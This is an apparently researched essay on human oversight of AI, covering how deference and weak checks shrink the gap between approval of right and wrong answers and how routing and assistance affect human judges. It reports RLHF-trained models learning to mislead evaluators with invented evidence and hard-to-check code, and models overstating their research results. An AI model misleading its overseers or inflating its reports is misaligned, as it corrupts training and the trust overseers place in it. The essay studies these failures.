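One way to make answers harder to check is to limit people's time. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some people had 30 seconds per puzzle and others had as long as they liked. People with the limit followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 74.6% for people without it, even though having less time to check should make people follow the chatbot more. Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis suggests the opposite effect, with people following about 80% of wrong answers under time pressure. It also suggests that people under time pressure who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one. A time limit reduces the time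 for consulting the chatbot as well as for checking it, so these results do not establish how the difficulty of checking affects deference.

How much more people defer when answers are harder to check may depend on what they have to check with. In a fact-checking study, *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed 162 people answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an AI's explanation of why the answer was right or wrong. The researchers had asked this AI to justify every answer, but it sometimes said that a wrong answer was wrong.

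Since 70% of the answers were right, people who judged every answer correctly would have accepted 70%. People with the whole article accepted 71.5%, those with the paragraphs 64.7%, and those with the AI's explanation 86.5%.

Irons and colleagues then separated short answers, such as the location of a study, from answers that drew on more of the article, such as a list of threats to the animal or a summary of the main finding. People were less accurate on the longer answers and less confident about them. The three groups accepted similar shares of the short answers, but on longer answers, people with an AI explanation accepted more, while people with the paragraphs tended to accept fewer.

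Missing evidence can therefore make people either more or less willing to accept an answer. Irons and colleagues suggest that people with the explanation may have accepted the AI's answer to save effort, and that people with the paragraphs may have preferred to reject an answer when the paragraphs did not settle it. Neither group had the full article, so the difference lies in what each had instead. People get a reason to accept an answer from an explanation that takes a side, but not from a paragraph that does not mention the claim.

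Failure to open the explanations also doesn't account for the rise among people who had them, because the researchers left out articles for which participants had opened the supporting material for fewer than four of the five answers. Most of the people who remained had opened the explanations and seem to have relied on them instead of their own judgement.

This comparison was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned their study around it. Longer answers also differ from short ones in ways besides being harder to check, such as containing more detail, which could make a mistake look more plausible. The participants were members of the public with no stake in the data, and Irons and colleagues expect that professional data curators might be less willing to accept an AI's explanation.

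### Reliance at work

Evidence from working life is more realistic but harder to interpret. Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used AI in their jobs and collected 936 examples of how they had used it (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*). People reported thinking less critically when they were more confident in the AI, and more critically when they were more confident in their own ability to do the task.

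This pattern could lead people to defer more as answers get harder to check. A lawyer who asks an AI about an unfamiliar branch of law is likely to feel less confident than usual and may therefore check less. But the survey relied on people's own accounts of how hard they had thought and did not measure how hard the answers were to check. People may also have thought less about some tasks because the AI really was good at them.

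Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Claude, found that people were less likely to question Claude's reasoning or check its facts when it had produced something that looked finished, such as a document or an app. This result is more about how polished an answer looks than how hard it is to check. A finished app can be easier to check than a paragraph of advice, because the user can run it. People may also test an app after the conversation ends, which would not appear in the data.

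### Evidence against a slope

In several studies, people did not rely more on AI or algorithms when tasks were harder. Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, varied the difficulty of a spatial reasoning task and found no clear difference in how often people agreed with the AI. Bogert and colleagues also mention two earlier studies that compared advice from algorithms with advice from people. One found that difficulty did not affect people's preference for algorithms, and the other found that people relied on algorithms less as the task became harder. Bogert and colleagues think that their experiments varied difficulty more strongly and precisely, which may explain the disagreement. But if only a large change in difficulty has an effect, reliance may rise only slightly over the range of difficulty that people usually meet.

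In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) found that people were less willing to use the best available algorithm when outcomes were hard to predict. They argue that people care a lot about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one, but much less about the difference between a bad forecast and a worse one. When an algorithm is unlikely to be almost exactly right, people may prefer a human guess that is worse on average but has a better chance of being almost exactly right.

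That result does not directly contradict the idea that people defer more when answers are harder to check, because an outcome that is hard to predict, such as rain, may be easy to check later. Participants also chose between two ways of making a forecast, whereas an overseer usually accepts or rejects a finished answer. But the result does show that people do not always respond to uncertainty by handing the decision to a machine.

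In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university about their AI use in three waves over six months, with between 21 and 36 people in each wave. They asked whether participants used AI for simple, difficult and complex problems.

| Wave | Used AI for simple problems | Used AI for difficult problems | Used AI for complex problems |
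|---|---|---|---|
| First (21 people) | 62% | 52% | 48% |
| Second (36 people) | 58% | 53% | 44% |
| Third (23 people) | 57% | 74% | 48% |

In the first two waves of the study by Hümmer and colleagues, people used AI most for simple problems. In the last wave, they used it most for difficult ones. Hümmer and colleagues emphasise this last finding, but the lead over simple problems comes from four people. In all three waves, people used AI least for complex problems.

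In the last wave, 86.4% of people said they could check an answer to a simple problem, 68.1% to a difficult one and 59.1% to a complex one. They did not use AI most for complex problems, as they would have if use rose with the difficulty of checking. Their plans for four mathematics problems were just as uneven. To work out 20% of 150, 4.3% would have used ChatGPT, while 39.1% would have used it for a geometry problem, 69.6% for a probability problem and 52.2% for the last problem, on maximising profit, which most people rated as complex. An earlier report on the same wave, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), also concludes that the decision to consult AI does not follow perceived difficulty in any simple way.

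However, how often people use an AI doesn't show how often they accept its answers. Someone might rarely ask an AI about complex problems but believe whatever it says when they do, or use it often for simple problems and check every answer. The study is therefore weak evidence against the idea that people defer more when answers are harder to check, though it gives good reason to doubt that people hand over more work as it gets harder.

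### How strong the claim is

Studies covering thousands of participants and very different tasks have firmly established that people often accept wrong answers from an AI, including on tasks where checking would take a minute. The exact rates are not a reliable guide to real work, because researchers made the AI wrong far more often than participants had reason to expect, and most participants were members of the public with little at stake.

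There is moderate evidence that people rely more on AI as tasks get harder. The experiments with crowd pictures, the search for posts and the unfamiliar cases all found this effect, but it ranged from small to modest, and other experiments have found none. Part of the increase is sensible, since people who know their own answer is poor have good reason to prefer somebody else's.

The narrower claim, that people defer more because answers are harder to check, has the least direct evidence. It follows from the cost-benefit account, and the maze experiments support it. But few studies vary how easy an answer is to check while keeping the difficulty of the task fixed, and even fewer record whether people checked. The fact-checking study also gives a reason to expect exceptions. People who saw an AI's explanation accepted harder answers more often than easier ones, while people who saw passages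 from the source tended to accept them less often.

An overseer of a very capable AI is likely to be closer to the people with the explanation. The AI can give a fluent argument for any answer, while independent evidence on the hardest questions may be scarce. It is therefore reasonable to plan for people to defer more as answers get harder to check, but not to assume that any experiment has measured how steeply deference will rise.

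## What oversight needs from a human judge, and what deference removes

An overseer's approval is useful to a developer only if the overseer approves right answers more often than wrong ones. An overseer who approves 95% of each doesn't help the developer tell them apart, and neither does one who approves 10% of each. The *acceptance gap* is the overseer's approval rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones. It is 1 for an overseer who never makes a mistake, and 0 for one who approves everything or decides by tossing a coin.

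### How deference narrows the gap

The *deference rate*, *d*, is the share of answers that an overseer accepts without checking. The overseer checks all the others. The catch rate, *s*, is again the chance that checking a wrong answer exposes the error, and the *false-rejection rate*, *f*, is the chance that the overseer rejects a right answer after checking it.

An overseer can accept an answer either by deferring or by checking it and finding nothing wrong. Overseers therefore accept right answers at the rate

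*d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)

and wrong answers at the rate

*d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)

Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves the acceptance gap:

(1 − *d*)(*s* − *f*)

The first factor is the share of answers the overseer checks, and the second is how well a check tells right from wrong.

Suppose a programmer reviews short scripts that an AI has written. The programmer approves 30% of them without checking, and on checking the rest, rejects 90% of the faulty scripts and 10% of the sound ones. The gap in approval rates between sound and faulty scripts is 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.56. The same programmer then reviews the AI's changes to a large, unfamiliar system. The programmer approves 80% of these without checking, and on checking the rest, rejects 50% of the faulty changes and 20% of the sound ones. The gap is now 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.06.

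The extra deference alone would have cut the gap from 0.56 to 0.16, and the poorer checks alone would have cut it to 0.21. Answers that are harder to check lower the catch rate, and they can also raise the false-rejection rate, because a correct but unfamiliar solution may look like a mistake. People may also defer more on such answers, but the poorer checks narrow the gap even if they don't.

The formula assumes that overseers defer equally often on right and wrong answers, but wrong answers may make them suspicious. If the programmer defers on 80% of the sound changes but only 60% of the faulty ones, the gap in the second example rises from 0.06 to 0.16. If the faulty changes look slightly more polished and the programmer defers on 90% of them, still deferring on 80% of the sound ones, the gap falls from 0.06 to 0.01. The gap can therefore depend as much on which answers people choose to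 check as on how many they check.

### Why accuracy can hide the loss

Accuracy, the share of an overseer's verdicts that are right, is a simpler measure, but a poor one when the AI is usually right. The table shows the two earlier examples and an overseer who accepts everything, for an AI that is right 95% of the time.

| Overseer | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Acceptance gap | Accuracy | Wrong answers among those accepted |
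|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing short scripts | 93% | 37% | 0.56 | 91.5% | 2.1% |
| Reviewing the large system | 96% | 90% | 0.06 | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Accepting everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 95.0% | 5.0% |

The overseer who never checks has the highest accuracy of the three, and the programmer reviewing short scripts has the lowest, although that review removes more than half of the mistakes. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so checking raises accuracy only if the catch rate is more than 19 times the false-rejection rate. A reviewer who rejects even 6% of right answers can't meet that condition, even by catching every mistake. As AI systems become more reliable, judging overseers by accuracy will favour those who defer, and a developer who chooses a method of oversight this way may end up choosing deference.

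### What training on such judgements rewards

When developers train an AI on people's judgements, the narrow gap also affects its later answers. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the AI gets one point for each answer the overseer accepts and nothing for the others. On average, a right answer then scores higher than a wrong one by exactly the acceptance gap. This difference is 0.56 points when the programmer reviews short scripts, but only 0.06 for the review of the large system.

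Even when a review accepts right answers more often than wrong ones on average, it can accept some kinds of wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose the second review catches half of the faulty changes overall but only 10% of those that come with a neat, confident explanation. It accepts 98% of these, compared with 96% of the sound changes. An AI that learns from the verdicts would then be rewarded slightly more often for writing faulty code with neat, confident explanations than for writing sound code.

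*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training can have this effect. The researchers trained two small language models, with about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long stories from the QuALITY reading test and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs to solve puzzles. The reading model was rewarded by a second model that predicted human ratings. In one version, those ratings came from people judging arguments about these questions, and in another, from chatbot users' general preferences. The researchers had too few human ratings to do the same for the programming model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

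They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers had ten. The table shows the share of wrong answers the judges accepted, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Rise in approval of all answers |
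|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

After training, people approved of more answers, but the models were correct barely more often. The trained reading model invented or selected evidence more convincingly and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Its faulty programs often passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, which the model had never seen.

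The evaluators' checks became worse at exposing mistakes, though the evaluators did not seem to be deferring more. Assuming they examined every answer, readers in the first reading experiment caught 35% of the wrong answers, down from 59%. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, its accuracy rose and its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem was what the original training had rewarded.

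These models were small by today's standards, and people judged under tight time limits. The programming result also comes from training on a stand-in for human judgement rather than human judgement itself. But a more capable model would probably be no worse at finding the kinds of mistakes that people miss.

More recent work asks how large the gap has to be for training to succeed. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with an unreliable automatic checker. Its central quantity is Youden's index, *J*, the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, so *J* is the acceptance gap under another name. If *p* is the model's chance of giving a wrong answer, then

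rate of change of *p* = −η × (*J* / σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

Here η sets the learning speed and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *J* is above zero, wrong answers eventually die out. If *J* is zero, the model drifts without improving, and if *J* is below zero, wrong answers take over.

In this analysis, even a gap of 0.06 is eventually enough for the model to learn. But the equation implies that a model that starts out wrong half the time would at first learn about five times more slowly from the programmer's review of the large system than from the review of short scripts.

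Experiments partly support this optimism. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added errors to the rewards in training and measured how well the model did on unit tests, which are small automatic checks of code. With 5% of right solutions rejected and 5% of wrong ones accepted, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong solutions was 0.9, and the best average score was 0.892. The score was 0.869 with both error rates at 30%, 0.851 at 40%, where the gap is only 0.2, and 0.781 at 50%, where there is no gap. Nearly all of these figures come from a single training run each, so the small differences may be due to chance.

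The errors in that experiment were random, so a model could not learn to exploit them, but a real checker's mistakes follow patterns. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with existing sets of tests that let some faulty programs through. The acceptance gap was positive on average and, as the theory predicts, faulty solutions did not become more common. Yet nearly half of the reward that the tests gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated on particular tasks. An overseer can have a respectable average gap of 0.46 with a gap of 0.56 on four-fifths of questions and only 0.06 on the hardest fifth.

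Automatic tests also stay the same during training unless somebody changes them. But a person's catch rate depends on what the AI has learned to write, and the 2024 experiments suggest that this rate can fall as training continues. A developer therefore can't measure a positive gap once and rely on the equation for the rest of training.

### People judging beyond their own knowledge

People who work with an AI can do well without being good at spotting its mistakes. This may partly explain the encouraging results of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants got 75.4% of exam questions right with a chatbot's help, compared with 57.2% for either the participants or the chatbot alone. The participants did check the chatbot's answers sensibly. They learned to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, and they asked about each option separately, resetting the conversation in between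 so that an earlier mistake would not carry over.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-examined those conversations in *Confirmation bias*. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication by the original team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the others. People presumably also ask more about harder questions, so the pattern does not prove that longer questioning was useless.

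Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest would get about 57% right. If they instead accepted the chatbot's answer on the rest, and the chatbot was right on 57% of those questions, they would get about 76% right. This rough estimate almost exactly matches participants' accuracy, and it assumes no ability to tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

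For the reading test, the same calculation gives 72%, below the 76.8% that participants achieved. Participants had a better way to check answers on this test, because they could ask the chatbot for a quotation and search the story for it. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on that test. Combining two sets of knowledge helps less as AI systems come to cover nearly everything their overseers know, but an overseer can check a quotation without already knowing the answer.

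Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using two-choice questions on subjects that most participants knew little about. The subjects were contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language with strict grammatical rules. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

In the first, 192 people in the United Kingdom each answered four questions after talking to GPT-3.5, without using the internet. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5 answered three of each person's four correctly when asked directly. They told participants that the assistant was usually but not always right, and gave them the questioning techniques from the earlier study.

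Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all of its answers. They did distinguish somewhat between right and wrong answers, moving towards the model's answer by 1.51 log-odds on average when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. For someone who starts undecided, these shifts lead to 82% and 69% confidence in the model's answer.

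The published figures also allow an estimate of the acceptance gap. Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model was wrong, a *correction rate* (the share of the AI's errors on which the human judge gives the right answer) of 37.5%. They therefore sided with the model in the other 62.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they sided with it in about 82% of the cases in which it was right, so the gap is about 0.2.

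Even that figure overstates how well participants checked the model. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies to different questions. Those 40 cases involved real checking, but the same methods would work less well against an AI that was consistently wrong or good at hiding its mistakes.

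Before the conversation, half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers, which is similar to a single round of debate between AI systems. They moved less far towards the model's own answer (1.07, compared with 1.60 for the others) and were more often right when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no clear benefit. Their stated probabilities were less accurate on average, because they relied less on a model that was right three times in four. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus made no clear difference.

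The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check the AI's answers. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they gave a first opinion, read an answer from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes while recording their screens. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Participants were not allowed to use other AI systems. Half also got a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to test its answer.

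Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. The list may have failed because its suggestions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help. In the first wave of 67 participants, people with the list did slightly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, which had only 39 participants, when the researchers paid $15 for each right answer and let people spend longer.

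The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, even when they earned a bonus for being right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, people's tendency to look for and favour information that supports their existing beliefs. A participant who had read a wrong answer could look up one of its true statements and take that statement's truth as support for the conclusion. Alternatively, the web itself may have made the wrong answer look plausible.

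Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time, so on average GPT-4's answers neither helped nor harmed accuracy. But the two best people in this small group got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw the AI's answers, while the two worst got 50% and 58%. If the pattern holds in a larger group, seeing an AI's answer may move both strong and weak judges towards the AI's accuracy. A developer who asked five such people for verdicts would then get closer to one independent opinion than five.

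The participants in the second experiment spent 20 minutes examining each answer, so they did not defer in the strict sense, but they still accepted many wrong answers. Requiring overseers to check answers, or even recording them while they check, lowers the deference rate without necessarily improving the checks.

### When the AI is the better judge

The participants in the first experiment would have scored four percentage points higher by accepting everything the model said. This suggests an objection to worrying about deference. If an AI is right more often than its overseer, overruling it mostly replaces right answers with wrong ones, so accepting its answers is rational.

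*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines a philosophical version of this argument. An *epistemic authority* is someone who is much better placed than you to know about a subject, as a doctor is for most patients. *Preemptionism* is the view that you should replace your own reasons with an authority's judgement instead of weighing one against the other. Its defenders usually point to the authority's track record. If a doctor diagnoses a rash correctly nine times in ten and you do so six times in ten, you will make more mistakes if you give weight to your own hunch than if you ignore it.

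Lange thinks this goes too far, especially with AI. An authority may be generally reliable but unaware of something you know, such as a drug the patient forgot to tell it about. When an AI's reasoning is hidden, people may wrongly assume it has already taken such facts into account. An AI may also show none of the hesitation or inconsistency that helps people recognise when a human expert is working beyond their competence. And someone who abandons their own reasons in favour of an unexplained verdict has nothing left to judge the next one with.

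As an alternative, Lange proposes treating the AI's answer as one strong reason among others. People should normally defer to an AI that has proved reliable, but reconsider if the question lies outside the area where the AI has been validated, if there are signs of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or if they have evidence the AI probably did not consider. Lange adds that few current systems meet the requirements for such trust, although some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

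This is a reasonable policy for a doctor or an engineer, and it allows a lot of deference. But it depends on somebody noticing when one of the exceptions applies. A person who defers to nearly everything will rarely notice repeated errors, so the policy needs other people, or the same person at other times, to keep checking.

Experts can be wrong to overrule an AI. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which a world expert could typically solve in a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and tools for calculation, got 49 of them right, at an average cost of less than $3. The researchers had initially marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. After the corrections,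 Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases.

Training a model on the original solutions would have penalised it for being right on those problems, and might have rewarded it for repeating the physicists' mistakes. The acceptance gap would then have been negative, with wrong answers accepted more often than right ones, even though the overseers were among the best in the world. For problems like these, an overseer who simply trusted Astra would have given better feedback than one who trusted the physicists.

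The researchers found the errors by checking again when the answers disagreed, not by trusting Astra. Lange recommends the same response when two reliable authorities conflict. Each problem had a definite numerical answer, so the physicists could redo the calculation to settle the disagreement. This procedure would miss a mistake that Astra and a physicist shared, because their answers would agree.

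### Why a track record needs checks

The case for deferring to an AI assumes that people know how reliable it is, but often an overseer's job is to find that out. Suppose one AI is right 95% of the time and another 50%. When reviewing short scripts, the programmer would accept 90% of the better AI's work and 65% of the worse one's. When reviewing the large system, the programmer would accept 95.7% and 93%. By the usual statistical standards, about 40 verdicts on each AI would be enough to tell them apart with the short scripts. With the large system it would take more than 1,100 on each, and if the programmer accepted everything, no number of verdicts would be enough.

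If an overseer judges an AI's answers by deferring to the AI, those judgments can't supply the track record that would justify deferring. Someone has to compare the AI's answers with the truth at some point. A track record is easiest to build from answers that are easy to check, but relying on it for harder questions is risky, because AI systems can be excellent at the first kind and poor at the second.

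In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether AI can do original research on AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which models try to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published but the models had never seen. The human technique lets an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite running experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Yet the models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved, according to Owen's full report (2026).

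An overseer who had read only the write-ups would have overrated the research. Epoch AI could recognize the overstatement because it had measured the results and had a human method to compare them with. Someone judging truly new research would often have no such comparison. The models that overstated their results were older than Astra, so the test does not show how far a newer model's account of its own work would mislead a reader.

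*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a similar contrast. Its researchers gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the original papers' authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Among other faults, the agents misjudged what makes research good enough to publish and kept pursuing approaches that had failed. The people who recognised these faults had already spent months on the same questions, which most overseers cannot do.

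Newer models still fall short on some ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that led its capabilities index. These tasks differ from physics problems in many ways besides being harder to check, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI is less reliable wherever checking is hard. But it does mean that 49 right answers out of 50 in physics are a poor reason to accept an AI's research plan without reading it.

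Chandra and colleagues describe a similar limit to their own results. In theoretical physics, a calculation with a definite answer comes late in the work, after researchers have built a theory and chosen a question worth asking. In their experience, which they say other researchers may not share, current AI agents are poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, and the new problems the agents propose focus on details that people find uninteresting.

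Users and overseers therefore need different justifications for deferring. A physicist who uses Astra for a routine calculation has good reason to accept the result, because other people have tested the model on similar problems. If those testers had also deferred to the model, their tests would give the physicist no reason to trust the result.

### Whether oversight is inverted

Oversight most needs independent judgement on the answers that people are least able to check and may be least willing to check. It may be fair to call this an inversion in where effort goes, but it is usually too strong to say that the signal reaching the AI is inverted.

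An inverted signal would favour wrong answers over right ones, so the acceptance gap would be negative. Deference that doesn't depend on whether an answer is right cannot cause this, because it multiplies the gap by 1 − *d*, which can shrink the gap to zero but not change its sign. The gap is negative only if the checks reject right answers more often than wrong ones. This could happen when an expert works from a flawed solution or an AI has learned which mistakes people miss. In those cases deference limits the damage, since an overseer who accepts everything does not steer the AI towards error.

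When the catch rate equals the false-rejection rate, the gap is zero however often the overseer checks. Someone who knows no Lojban and rejects 30% of both right and wrong translations gives no more information by checking all of them than by checking none. Bonuses, reminders or a rule against approving unread work may persuade such a person to check more, but the extra checks add no information.

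Checking one more answer in ten would widen the gap by 0.08 for the programmer reviewing short scripts, but by only 0.03 for the review of the large system, because the checks there are much poorer. Better checks, in turn, help less when few answers are checked. If better tools raised the catch rate on the large system from 50% to 90%, but the programmer still accepted four changes in five unread, the gap would grow from 0.06 to 0.14. With the same tools, it would reach 0.49 if the programmer accepted only 30% of changes unread.

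## Showing judges evidence instead of verdicts, and choosing which cases they see

A developer can widen the acceptance gap, (1 − *d*)(*s* − *f*), by getting judges to check more answers or by making their checks better at telling right from wrong. AI can help with both. *Assistance* changes what judges see alongside an answer, such as search results, quotations or another AI's verdict. *Routing*, also called hybridisation, changes which answers judges see. An AI decides most cases itself and passes the rest to human judges.

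Assistance is supposed to raise the catch rate, *s*, but it can also raise the deference rate, *d*, by giving people a reason to stop checking. Routing deliberately leaves most answers unchecked and is meant to direct the remaining checks to the answers most likely to be wrong.

### Sending people the doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues tested both methods on their 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Their AI rater splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, quotes relevant passages, explains whether each claim is accurate, and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured the AI's confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with it.

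When the confidence was above 0.62, they accepted the AI's verdict. Otherwise they used the majority vote of several people, which decided 280 sentences, about one in seven. The combination was right on 89.3% of all the sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for the human majority alone. It got about 30 more sentences right than the AI did.

Routing works here because the AI was unsure more often when its verdict was wrong. The published figures imply that the 280 sentences that people checked contained 47% of the AI's wrong verdicts but only 10% of its right ones. If the AI's verdict is the answer under review, the deference rate was 53% for wrong answers and 90% for right ones. With judges given the study's best form of help, the acceptance gap is about 0.28. If people had checked 280 random sentences and judged them equally well, the gap would have been only about 0.06.

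Better human judgement could not have corrected the other 53% of the AI's mistakes, about 125 sentences, because the method never sent them to a person.

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which may make the result look slightly better than it is, although a range of thresholds beat the AI alone. The paper also gives two different figures for the human majority's accuracy in this first wave, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix.

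### Quotations, reasoning and labels

In a second wave, Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help against no help, with a separate group of about 72 people for each condition. The table shows how accurately individual raters judged the 280 doubtful sentences in three of these conditions.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
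| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.33 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 0.43 |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | about 0.31 |

The 45% and the gaps are estimates based on the paper's other figures. Raters could choose among several verdicts, which the researchers sorted into accurate and inaccurate. The estimates assume that everyone who misjudged a sentence when the AI was wrong sided with the AI. Some may instead have said that they could not assess the sentence, which also counted as a mistake.

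Only search results with selected quotations clearly improved people's overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The AI's full output helped even more when the AI was right, but it made people much worse at correcting the AI's mistakes, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The AI's verdict with a confidence score, but no reasoning, also made people significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong.

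One reason may be that a quotation could be accurate and useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. A program checked that the quotations came word for word from web pages. The reasoning and labels, however, always supported the AI's conclusion, which was wrong for about two in five of these sentences. Selecting the evidence also mattered, since search results without selected quotations neither helped nor harmed, possibly because people ignored them.

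Lack of effort is a less likely explanation. Every form of help made people spend longer on each sentence, and the instructions warned them repeatedly that the material could mislead. In a further experiment, people could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Without help, the bonus raised their accuracy on the AI's mistakes from 61.4% to 67.1%. Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on these mistakes than those without help. The reasoning seems to have made people catch fewer mistakes even when they were checking.

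To combine routing with the best form of help, the researchers collected more ratings from people who had search results and quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when those sentences went to people without help. But this run was open to everyone who had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

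A third wave makes that more likely. By then, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and routing to them reached 90.3%, half of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3%. The quotations no longer gave a clear benefit. Showing raters the AI's full output with its confidence score now did harm overall, lowering accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Help that suits beginners can therefore become useless or harmful to the same people later, so a developer has to keep testing it against no help at all.

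### A wider range of questions

This method is well suited to checking a single sentence against the web, because one quotation can show whether the sentence is true. Rishub Jain, who co-led that study, also led two later studies on more varied tasks, and their results were less encouraging.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked 420 people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini questions on specialist knowledge, obscure facts, long stories and logic puzzles. They also asked whether an AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious in transcripts where it might be deceiving its user. Of 1,886 questions, they dropped 300 that were too easy for the AI, used some of the rest to set the routing rules, and measured the results on 952.

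The human majority was right on 49.9% of these questions and the AI on 68.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points (about four questions) better than the AI alone. The researchers estimated that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

Routing questions to people had little room to improve accuracy, because people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones those were. On the deception transcripts, the AI was more confident in a randomly chosen correct judgement than in a randomly chosen wrong one only about 50% of the time, so sending people the transcripts with the lowest confidence is no better than choosing transcripts at random. Recalibrating the scores, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, cannot fix this, because the scores don't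 separate right judgements from wrong ones.

The researchers also tested whether the AI could help people on 122 questions where it was unusually unsure. People saw the AI's two most likely answers to each question, with a short explanation of each answer. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%.

Nearly all of the reliable improvement came on questions the AI had got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points, from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the AI had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, from 19.3% to 24.6%, with a confidence interval from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 12.7. People still followed the AI's suggestions 61% of the time on the questions it had got wrong. Unlike the reasoning and labels in the fact-checking study, the candidate answers did not measurably weaken people's ability to correct the AI, but they did not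 clearly strengthen it either. Participants in every condition could also search the internet and consult other AI tools, which makes the effect of the candidate answers harder to isolate.

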